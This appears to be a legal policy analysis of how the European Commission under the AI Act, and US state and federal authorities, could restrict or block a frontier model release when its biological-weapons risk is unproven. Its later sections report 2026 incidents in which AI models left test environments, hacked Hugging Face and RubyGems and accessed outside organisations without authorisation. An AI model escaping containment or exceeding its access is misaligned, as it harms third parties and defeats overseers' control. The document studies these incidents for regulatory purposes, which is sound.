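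Suppose instead that the company had published the text of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It would have to keep its filters at least as robust as the policy's benchmark, maintain its other protections, and explain why the benefits of release justified the risk. Its chief executive could approve the launch for 15 December on the same evidence, and the uncertainty about biological weapons would not require a delay. The state's strongest argument would be that the new filters were weaker than the benchmark. Testers could settle that by running the same attacks on both, without finding out what the model could do for someone who got past the filters.

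## The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it, and to fine a developer that refuses. By early December it had not publicly made such a request. A developer's inability to show that its model is safe would probably not justify a request without something more, such as careless testing by the developer or filters that the Commission's own experts had broken. But a lack of evidence does give the Commission good grounds to demand documents and run its own tests on the model.

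### From questions to tests

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission the exclusive power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. On its help site for the Act, the Commission calls its regular discussions with developers, known as technical compliance dialogues, "a first tool of choice" and says it reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not sufficient.

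The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information under Article 91. It can ask for the documentation that developers draw up under Article 55 and anything else it needs to assess their compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines. A developer that lacks evidence may truthfully answer that it does not know what its model can do, but it may not leave out conflicting results. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that refusing a request or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own".

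The Scientific Panel can prompt the Commission to act by sending the Office a qualified alert under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel could identify such a risk in a model that some biologists had rated as equal to a specialist. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority and must include a justification and the relevant facts.

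The Office may also evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 92 of the AI Act allows an evaluation to assess compliance when the information the Office has gathered is "insufficient", or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the panel. Neither ground requires evidence that the model is dangerous. Conflicting test results will often be insufficient to show whether the developer did enough, so the Commission can test a model because the evidence is unclear.

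Under the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, evaluators' access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The developer must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission may require it to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Evaluators could therefore test the model with and without its filters, and the developer could not prepare for their questions by monitoring their tests. Before August, the Commission could only ask for access. The Next Web reports that the Commission had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

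Even so, the evaluators might find out no more than the developer did, because they cannot build a dangerous pathogen either. They are more likely to learn something new about the filters, which they can safely attack for weeks. It is unclear whether the Commission has enough people to do this. When it appoints outside experts, it must take into account any contract they have had with any developer in the previous 12 months, a sensible rule that is restrictive in a small field. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin, and cites a recommendation that the EU raise its staff for supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. The Commission announced in July that it would set up an EU evaluation capacity, covering cybersecurity, which it expects to be operational in 2027.

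### Article 93 and its missing condition

If the answers or the tests worry the Commission, it may request three kinds of measures under Article 93 of the AI Act "where necessary and appropriate".

| Point | What the Commission may request | Further condition in the text |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| (b) | Measures to mitigate risk | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level" |
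| (c) | Restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it | None |

Point (a) covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which matters most here. Article 53 sets out documentation and copyright duties for developers of general-purpose models, and Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. So the Commission can use point (a) to make a company complete its documentation, but not to make it repeat a biology test that fell short of the state of the art. The drafters may have overlooked this or thought point (b) was the right tool for systemic risk. The Commission can still fine a developer for breaching Article 55 and suggest better tests in a dialogue.

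Point (b) requires an evaluation, so the Commission cannot use it based on the developer's documents alone, however alarming they are. But a "concern" requires much less than proof. Suppose the Commission's experts get past a model's biology filters after 30 hours and obtain detailed advice on a failing experiment. They have substantiated a concern, even though they still do not know whether the advice would let an attacker succeed. They have not substantiated one if they attack the filters for four weeks without success and can only add that somebody else might do better.

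Read literally, point (c) lets the Commission take a model off the market on less evidence than it needs under point (b) to request a better filter. The principle that a harsher measure cannot require weaker grounds would support applying the condition in point (b) to point (c) as well. However, that condition does not quite fit, because point (c) also applies to models without systemic risk, for instance when a company persistently ignores its documentation duties, and an evaluation of systemic risk would be pointless there.

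Recital 164 suggests a better reading of "necessary". The recital, which accompanies the article in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, describes requests for measures, including withdrawal, as ways to enforce "compliance with the obligations". If that is their purpose, a withdrawal is "necessary" only when the developer has breached a duty or is about to. Christoph similarly treats withdrawal as the last step in a sequence, for cases of non-compliance or serious systemic risk. The Commission could reply that recitals cannot add conditions to an article, and that a withdrawal may be necessary to contain a danger even if the developer has done nothing wrong. No court has ruled on this.

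### Whether missing proof is enough

Recital 164 supports the reading that the Commission must find a breach of Article 55 before it can restrict or withdraw a model. It could probably find one if a company had barely tested its model, and could then ask the company to restrict the model until it has run proper tests. A company that used the best methods available and still could not tell whether the risk was acceptable has probably met its duty of effort, so there would be no breach for a withdrawal to remedy.

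Even if point (c) does not require a breach, the Commission must act proportionately. Under EU law, a measure must be suitable for its aim, no milder measure may work as well, and its burden must not be excessive. Imagine a model with 40 million users in the EU, of whom 40,000 ask advanced questions about biology. Withdrawing it would affect all 40 million because of a doubt that concerns a thousandth of them. Limiting advanced biology to vetted laboratories would remove most of the same risk and affect at most those 40,000. A full withdrawal for lack of proof would therefore seldom be lawful, but a partial or temporary restriction might be.

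The Commission's best argument is the precautionary principle. EU courts allow authorities to protect health before scientists have settled how serious a risk is. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, although scientists had not proved that its use would make human infections harder to treat. The court also held that an authority may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. Before acting, it must have the available evidence assessed as thoroughly as possible.

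This lowers the standard of proof without moving the burden to the company. The Commission took the same view in its 2000 communication on the precautionary principle. It accepted that lawmakers may require a producer to prove safety in particular cases, but rejected this as a general rule. Feed additives were such a case, since farmers could use only those that the EU had authorised. The AI Act does not require general-purpose models to be authorised, so the Commission would have less freedom than the Council had against Pfizer.

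The Commission's case for a temporary restriction would depend on why the developer cannot show that the risk is acceptable. It would have hardly any case if the model has failed every test of dangerous biological ability and the developer merely cannot exclude some undiscovered ability, because the risk is then close to hypothetical. It would have a reasonable case if three of six expert testers found the model as useful as a specialist and outsiders partly broke its filters, because there is then evidence of a risk and only its size is uncertain.

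### Hearings, refusals and courts

Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and close the matter without imposing a measure. Christoph compares this with competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their conduct.

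Such a settlement is useful when evidence about a model is lacking, because neither side has to concede what the model can do. A company could promise to keep advanced biology behind an identity check until independent testers had reported. If it broke that promise, the Commission could prove it from the company's access records, without assessing the model's abilities in biology. The Commission's implementing regulation allows it to reopen a closed case if the company breaks a commitment, if the company's information was misleading, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. It is less certain that the Commission could fine the company for the broken promise alone, because the Act provides for fines when a company ignores a measure "requested" under Article 93, and the company had offered this one.

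If there is no settlement, Article 94 gives the developer the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's general regulation on product inspections. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the developer at least ten working days to respond before imposing it, unless the matter is too urgent.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company that refuses a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €5 billion could owe €150 million, whereas the maximum in California is $1 million per violation. The same ceiling applies to breaching the Act's duties, giving misleading information and denying evaluators access. Article 101 has no lower ceiling for the last two, although Christoph gives one of 1 percent. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally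 or negligently, which should be easy after a written refusal.

Imposing a fine would take time because the Commission must first open proceedings, send preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, and give the company's outside lawyers access to the Commission's file. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. Meanwhile, the model may remain available, since nothing in these articles allows the Commission to switch off servers in another country. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to calculate an amount, but it expressly empowers the Commission only to impose fines. A company that earned more from a model each year than it expected to pay could keep selling it, although it would be risking its other business in the EU.

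A developer can also challenge the Commission in the EU's Court of Justice, which can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The court has unlimited jurisdiction over fines and may cancel, reduce or increase them. It would review a restriction more narrowly, checking whether the Commission had its facts right, gave adequate reasons, followed the procedure and avoided any manifest error in its technical assessment. This narrower review helps the Commission when evidence is lacking, because the judges could find its concern well substantiated without deciding whether the model is dangerous. The developer would also have to comply during the case unless the court suspended the measure, which EU judges rarely do because of lost revenue alone.

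### Could the Commission stop a first release?

The Act has no approval stage, and a company can withdraw or recall a model only after releasing it. The Commission's clearest power to act before release is in its implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 5(3) of the regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". To order them, the Commission must have found an apparent infringement of the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

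A developer could challenge the rule itself. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which authorise it to set arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may end in fines. Neither article mentions emergency orders. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, expressly empowers the Commission to order interim measures, in words very similar to the rule's. This suggests that lawmakers would have included the power in the AI Act if they had meant to grant it.

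The Commission has two reasonable answers. In *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases although the regulation it was enforcing did not mention them. The Commission could also argue that Article 93 already lets it request a restriction, so the new rule only speeds this up. But requesting a restriction differs from ordering one, and an emergency power is an odd fit among procedural safeguards. The outcome of a challenge is hard to predict.

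Article 5(3) may also be narrower than it looks. In EU product law, "making available" covers every supply of a product, while "placing on the market" covers only the first. An order preventing a model from "being made available" could therefore mean only stopping further supply of a model already on the market. But the wording is broad enough to cover a first release too, and an emergency power that could not be used before launch would be much less useful.

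The remaining obstacle is the need for an apparent infringement. Doubt about a model's biology skills is not an infringement, though poor testing can be. That holds only if the duty to test already applies before release, which some lawyers deny. The Commission's first enforcement test raises that question.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model also left its test environment and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar case in September. The legal question in these cases is whether the Commission can act on something that happens during testing. Evidence is not the issue, because nobody disputes that the models could break into computers.

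On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began, its officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The requests covered security, independent external testing and monitoring after release, and the Commission separately asked about training data. The breadth of the requests suggests routine supervision more than suspicion of any one company.

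On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a speech opening a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, which the Commission had convened to discuss models escaping human control. The requests on security covered, among other things, whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen, also on 9 October, called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules" and stood ready to take "all necessary steps".

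Virkkunen did not name any company in Dublin, but Euronews reported that day that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and then sent its requests. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round or came later.

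Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected EU-based organisations. That could matter legally, because the Act's definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact on the EU market.

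A failure to report may be a simpler case. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission could prove the omission without a dispute over how dangerous the models were, but could punish it only if the duty to report covers models in testing.

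How fast the Commission acts may depend on politics. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under another law. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

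### Do the duties reach a model in testing?

The companies' case starts with the text of the Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before release from the whole Act. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. If a model in testing falls outside that definition, its developer has no duties under Article 55 for it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around the moment when a product reaches the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to earlier stages.

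The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". It can point to Article 55, which covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations", even where a company uses its own model only internally. Some of the duties would also make little sense if they began only at release, since a developer has to evaluate a model beforehand to know what it is releasing.

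That last argument is not conclusive, because a law can require a company to have tested its model by the day of release without regulating the tests as they happen. On this view, a developer that tests badly breaches Article 55 only when it releases the model. The reference to "development" then means that a company releasing a model must have dealt with the risks that arose while it was building the model. Recital 97 is harder to reconcile with this view, but it also excludes models used solely for research before their release from the definition.

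The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A developer that lost control of a laboratory test was not running such a trial, even if the model entered another company's servers. The exception therefore probably does not apply, although it is strange that a company should be legally better off because its model reached real systems by accident.

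The companies seem to have the better argument if a model is never released. Their position is much weaker if the model was already on sale when it escaped, because the exclusion covers only what happens before release. If they released it after the escape, the Commission could treat the escape as evidence that they had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of losing control of it. Bloomberg's sources went further, arguing that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument depends on the Commission's wider reading. Companies that run a new model behind an existing product may lose the exclusion earlier than they expect, since the Commission regards this as placing the model on the market.

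Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised a practical problem with Soares. A company can respond to a restriction by shutting the model down and using a different one, so the Commission should focus on preventing the next incident. Pandit suggested that it clarify which safeguards it could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company has solved its safety problems. Under Article 93 as it stands, binding commitments are probably the easiest way for the Commission to obtain such a general change in a company's testing.

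The dispute determines when the Commission can first intervene against a developer that lacks evidence of acceptable risk. If the Commission is right about the lifecycle, inadequate testing can be an infringement before launch, and an interim order could stop the release. If the companies are right, the infringement begins at launch, and the Commission can act only once the model is public.

### The example developer and the AI Office

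The AI Office should have the example developer's name and notification from the time of training, and its Framework by 8 December, a week before the planned launch. It could ask for the outside testers' results with a short deadline and learn that the testers had only a few weeks and partly bypassed the filters. If the company still intended to launch, the Office could raise Measure 4.2 of the Code of Practice, in which the company promised not to release a model without determining that its risk is acceptable.

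If the company ignored the warning, the Commission could issue an interim order before the launch, but doing so would be risky. It would have to base the order on the hurried testing and any weaknesses the company had not fixed. The company would respond that Article 55 did not yet apply and that the Commission had no power to make the order. The Commission would have a stronger case on 16 December, once Article 55 applied.

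The ordinary procedure is much slower. Suppose the company uses the Code's 15-day extension and sends its full results on 7 January 2027. The Office asks for access to the model that day and gets it a week later. Its experts spend four weeks, until 11 February, trying to bypass the filters. The company then has ten working days to comment, so the Commission could not request a restriction before 26 February, more than ten weeks after the launch.

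If the experts had broken the filters by then, the Commission would have grounds for a "serious and substantiated concern" and could ask the company to confine advanced biology to vetted laboratories. If the experts had failed, the Commission would have little basis for a request, and the model would stay on the market even though nobody knew whether it could give expert-level help. The company could avoid the procedure by offering that restriction as a binding commitment in December, which the Commission would have good reason to accept.

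## Whether any American authority can stop a release

No American statute gives an authority a general power to keep a frontier model off the market because its risk is too high. California and New York enforce their AI laws with fines, so an official who wants to stop a release has to use a law written for another purpose. A state attorney general can ask a court for an injunction, but would usually need to show that the developer broke a rule or made a false claim, and an unproven risk would seldom be enough. The federal government can act faster through export controls, which it used against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 without first persuading a judge that the model was dangerous.

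### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The Attorney General can seek an injunction against anyone who engages or "proposes to engage" in such a practice, so a court can act before a launch. District attorneys and some city attorneys can also sue, but private people can do so only if they have lost money or property.

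The state's best argument rests on the word "unlawful." In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court said that the unfair competition law "borrows" violations of other laws and lets people sue over them separately. A breach of SB 53 would be an obvious violation to borrow. SB 53's penalty clause, *California Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows only the Attorney General to sue for the fine and does not mention injunctions. A developer could argue that the legislature meant the fine to be the only sanction, since it had provided for injunctions in SB 1047 but left them out of SB 53.

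A developer would probably lose an argument that SB 53 rules out claims under California's Unfair Competition Law. Remedies under that law add to those in other statutes unless a statute expressly provides otherwise, and SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed claims that borrowed a federal banking statute, although Congress had repealed the private right to sue under it.

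The judge's order would have to fit the violation. If a company called its model "proven safe" after inconclusive tests, a court would order it to stop saying so, but the model could stay on sale. If the company had not published its transparency report, the court might hold up the release until it did, which could take only a few hours. But if the company had promised in its framework to withhold any model until it determined that the risk was acceptable, releasing a model without that determination would be the violation. A court could then forbid the release until the company had made the determination.

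In that last case the state would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, or even prove much about the harm to the public at the start of the lawsuit. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), when a public authority seeks an injunction that a statute expressly allows, and is likely to win, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut that presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the court must then compare the two harms.

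If the company has broken no rule, the Attorney General would have to argue that the release was "unfair". California courts disagree about what this means in consumer cases, but some weigh the harm a practice causes against its benefits, and an unproven risk could count in that balance. *Cel-Tech* protects conduct that the legislature has expressly permitted, not conduct that it has merely failed to prohibit, so SB 53's silence would not end the case. But a judge would have to decide how much risk is too much, a question that Governor Newsom kept from the courts by vetoing SB 1047. The state would probably lose if its only evidence came from expert testers who disagreed and the company had millions of satisfied customers.

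### New York's Executive Law 63(12)

New York's attorney general can go to court under section 63(12) of the Executive Law to stop "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" or persistent fraud or illegality in business. An act counts as repeated if it affects more than one person, which a public release always does. Illegality covers violations of almost any law, and fraud includes unintentional misrepresentation. In *People v. Greenberg* (2016), the state's highest court held that the attorney general can get a permanent injunction by showing a reasonable likelihood of continuing violations, without showing irreparable harm.

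From 1 January 2027, a breach of the RAISE Act will be an illegal act of this kind. The simplest case is a breach of the registration rule, where a court could order an unregistered company to stop operating its model in the state. The company could then end the ban by filing its disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs, regardless of its biology test results. New York could also go to court over a company's breach of its own framework, as California could. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the new office can pass on the incident reports it receives, so the attorney general may hear of problems early.

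Section 63(12) does not fit an unproven risk well, because a company that releases a model and honestly reports inconclusive tests does not commit fraud and ordinarily does nothing illegal. The attorney general could get around this by using New York's general consumer law, which since early 2026 has also prohibited unfair practices. A practice can be unfair if it is "likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. It would be hard to show that injury is likely when nobody knows whether a model's designs for a pathogen would work.

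### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something everyone shares, such as public health or safety. A factory that pollutes a town's water is the standard example. The state must show that the interference is substantial and that its seriousness outweighs the usefulness of the conduct, but it does not need to prove that the company broke a statute. A breach of SB 53 or the RAISE Act would help show that a developer acted unreasonably, but it would not show that the public had been harmed.

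Courts can stop a nuisance before it happens. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste site above an abandoned coal mine and remove the waste, although nobody had yet been hurt. The majority relied on evidence that the site was highly likely to cause serious harm. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but argued that courts should intervene at a much lower probability when the possible harm is devastating.

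A state could not meet the majority's standard with inconclusive test results. Under Justice Ryan's approach it would have a real argument, because few harms are as devastating as an engineered epidemic. But that approach was one judge's opinion in a case about leaking chemicals, where experts could at least study the soil. An AI developer would also point out that its model harms nobody unless a criminal uses it. That defence worked for gun makers in *People v. Sturm, Ruger* (2003), in which a New York appeals court dismissed the attorney general's nuisance claim. New York's legislature has since changed the rule for guns, but not for software.

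Proving that the developer knew of a hazard is a further obstacle. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was hazardous. A developer that lacks evidence of acceptable risk knows only that its model may be hazardous. Courts have not yet faced the question of whether that is enough, but a court that wanted to hold the developer liable could reasonably treat the known possibility as the hazard.

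### Florida's motion against OpenAI

The closest thing to a test of these powers is in Florida, where the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a Highlands County court on 28 September 2026 to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The motion, part of a consumer-protection lawsuit that Florida filed in June, also asks the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety, reliability and accuracy. *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports Uthmeier's argument that the company has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology.

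Florida relies on what OpenAI's agents have done rather than on doubts about what a model might do. It cites the attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems and attempts to hack US government websites, among other acts. It also uses the company's own calls for a slowdown against it: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

That line works better as rhetoric than as a legal argument, since a company can support regulation of its whole industry without consenting to an order that binds it alone. The remedy is also a problem. A court can easily order a company to stop misleading customers or collecting children's data, but a ban on building new models goes well beyond those violations, and a county judge in Florida would be supervising research that happens largely in California. The request would still matter where evidence about risk is missing, because if the court granted it,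 OpenAI would need independent guardrails before it could develop another model, and Florida would not have to show that the next one was dangerous.

A federal judge sent Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI back to state court in September, holding that complete preemption did not apply (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Complete preemption concerns which court hears a case, so OpenAI can still argue that federal law overrides particular claims. The state court had apparently not ruled on the injunction by early December.

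### What the federal government can do

Most federal arrangements for testing models before release are voluntary, as the table sets out.

| Federal power | Voluntary or binding | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with the Commerce Department's AI centre | Voluntary | No |
| Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, on tests of hacking ability | Voluntary | No, but a company that takes part may wait up to 30 days |
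| White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 | "Morally binding" | No |
| Export controls | Binding | Yes, for foreign users, and in practice perhaps for everyone |
| Emergency powers | Binding | Doubtful, and untested for this purpose |
| Procurement rules | Binding on government purchases | No |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Binding | Only if the release is deceptive or unfair |

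The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements let its staff test new models before and after release and suggest improvements, but the companies decide what to do with the results.

President Trump's order of June 2026 created a second channel. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) presents it as a sharp change of policy, because the administration had until then mostly resisted oversight. Under the order, the National Security Agency leads classified tests of how well a model can hack. If a participating company's model reaches the classified threshold, the company is asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first "trusted partners" receive the model. According to Tech Times'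 *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

The order does little about biological weapons because its tests cover only hacking. It is also hard for outsiders to examine. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models instead. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House completed the detailed testing framework in August but had not published it by September.

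The accord of 29 September is even looser. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a single page calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start". A company that broke the accord would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

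Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to export sensitive technology on national security grounds, and can notify a single company of the requirement by letter. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the usual rules for court review of federal agencies, so the department does not have to prove its case before it acts.

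Fable 5 is the clearest case of an American authority stopping a frontier model. The order, which lasted 18 days, covered only foreign nationals but led Anthropic to shut the model down for everyone. The government withdrew it before any court had to decide whether it was lawful. Its legality was open to dispute because older Commerce guidance distinguished remote use of software from export. Export controls also generally exclude published technology, so a developer that published its model's weights online for anyone to download might escape them, although nobody could recall the model afterwards.

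The president's emergency powers are poorly suited to stopping a release. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. An American company's release to American customers hardly meets those conditions. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders first and demand information from industry. President Biden used it in a 2023 order to make developers report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Neither act expressly lets a president forbid a product because it is unsafe.

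The government can refuse to buy a developer's models. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military uses of its models, and the company sued. The label threatened Anthropic's business with the government and its contractors, but the company's models stayed on public sale.

The Federal Trade Commission can ask a court to stop a company that is deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly, or is about to. To be unfair, a practice must cause injury or be "likely" to. In its 2016 decision against LabMD, a medical laboratory with poor data security, the Commission reasoned that a low probability can be enough if the possible injury is very large. That reasoning would fit a developer that cannot show its model's risk is acceptable. An appeals court set aside the Commission's order in 2018 because it told LabMD to overhaul its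 security without specifying how. An order to make a model "acceptably safe" would have the same problem.

### The threat to the state laws

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge "onerous" laws, and put some broadband funding at risk for states that have them. The law firm Alston & Bird expected the task force to challenge both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

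The order does not itself override any state law. Only an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, can do that. Challengers have had trouble winning such rulings. In March 2026 xAI failed to block a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge found the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" did not show that it would probably win. The developer has the burden of proof in such a case. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

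Congress could do what the order cannot. The White House (2026) has proposed a national framework that would preempt state AI laws without creating a new regulator, and the FRONTIER Act would displace many of the states' rules. Neither has become law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes federal legislation as largely stalled. Stanton expects that what can pass will change when Democrats control both houses from January, though Trump could still veto bills.

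States' power to get injunctions would depend heavily on the wording of any such statute. If Congress displaced only laws written specifically for AI, the Unfair Competition Law, section 63(12) and public nuisance would survive. But a state could no longer base a claim on a breach of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, its best ground for stopping a release. It would be left with false advertising, which rarely justifies taking a model off the market, and with nuisance, which is hard to prove.

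### Proposals for a power to block

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would consist of risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already has a 14-day version of this wait.

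The two ideas treat uncertainty differently. Blocking training requires someone to judge that it is risky, so the result would depend on the standard of proof and on who bears the burden. The waiting period would apply to a company whatever its tests showed. It would give evaluators three months to find out more, but that would not help if the missing evidence could only come from an experiment that nobody can safely run. Both ideas mainly concern how companies build models, and a public release would need its own rule.

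Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company is asking for rules that it can afford and smaller rivals cannot. The worry is fair, because embedded evaluators and months of waiting would cost a start-up proportionately more than Anthropic, which already works with such evaluators. But the rules may still be necessary, and a law could exempt small developers, as much of SB 53 does. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

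A stronger objection comes from Amodei's own company, Anthropic, which insisted that the evidence against Fable 5 was thin when the government cut the model off. Only a power that officials can use without proof works reliably when evidence is lacking, but that is also the kind of power an administration can most easily turn against a company it dislikes. An independent evaluator and quick court review would reduce that danger but slow the process somewhat.

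A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would prohibit anyone from developing or releasing superintelligent AI. The definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

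The magazine Reason objected that the ban would criminalise today's AI, and the first half of the definition can be read that way. The second half would be hard to enforce, because a prosecutor would have to establish what a system is capable of, and inconclusive tests cannot show that. The pause avoids both problems because it does not depend on any test result, and the review process that would follow it could put the burden of proof on developers, as drug approval does. When Sanders announced the bill in September, its support in Congress was unclear, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). It has not become law.

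### The example developer and American authorities

The example developer plans to release its model on Tuesday, 15 December. California's Attorney General will probably first learn of the divided testers and the partly broken filters from the transparency report the company publishes that day. An injunction before the launch is therefore realistic only if an employee has already told the state.

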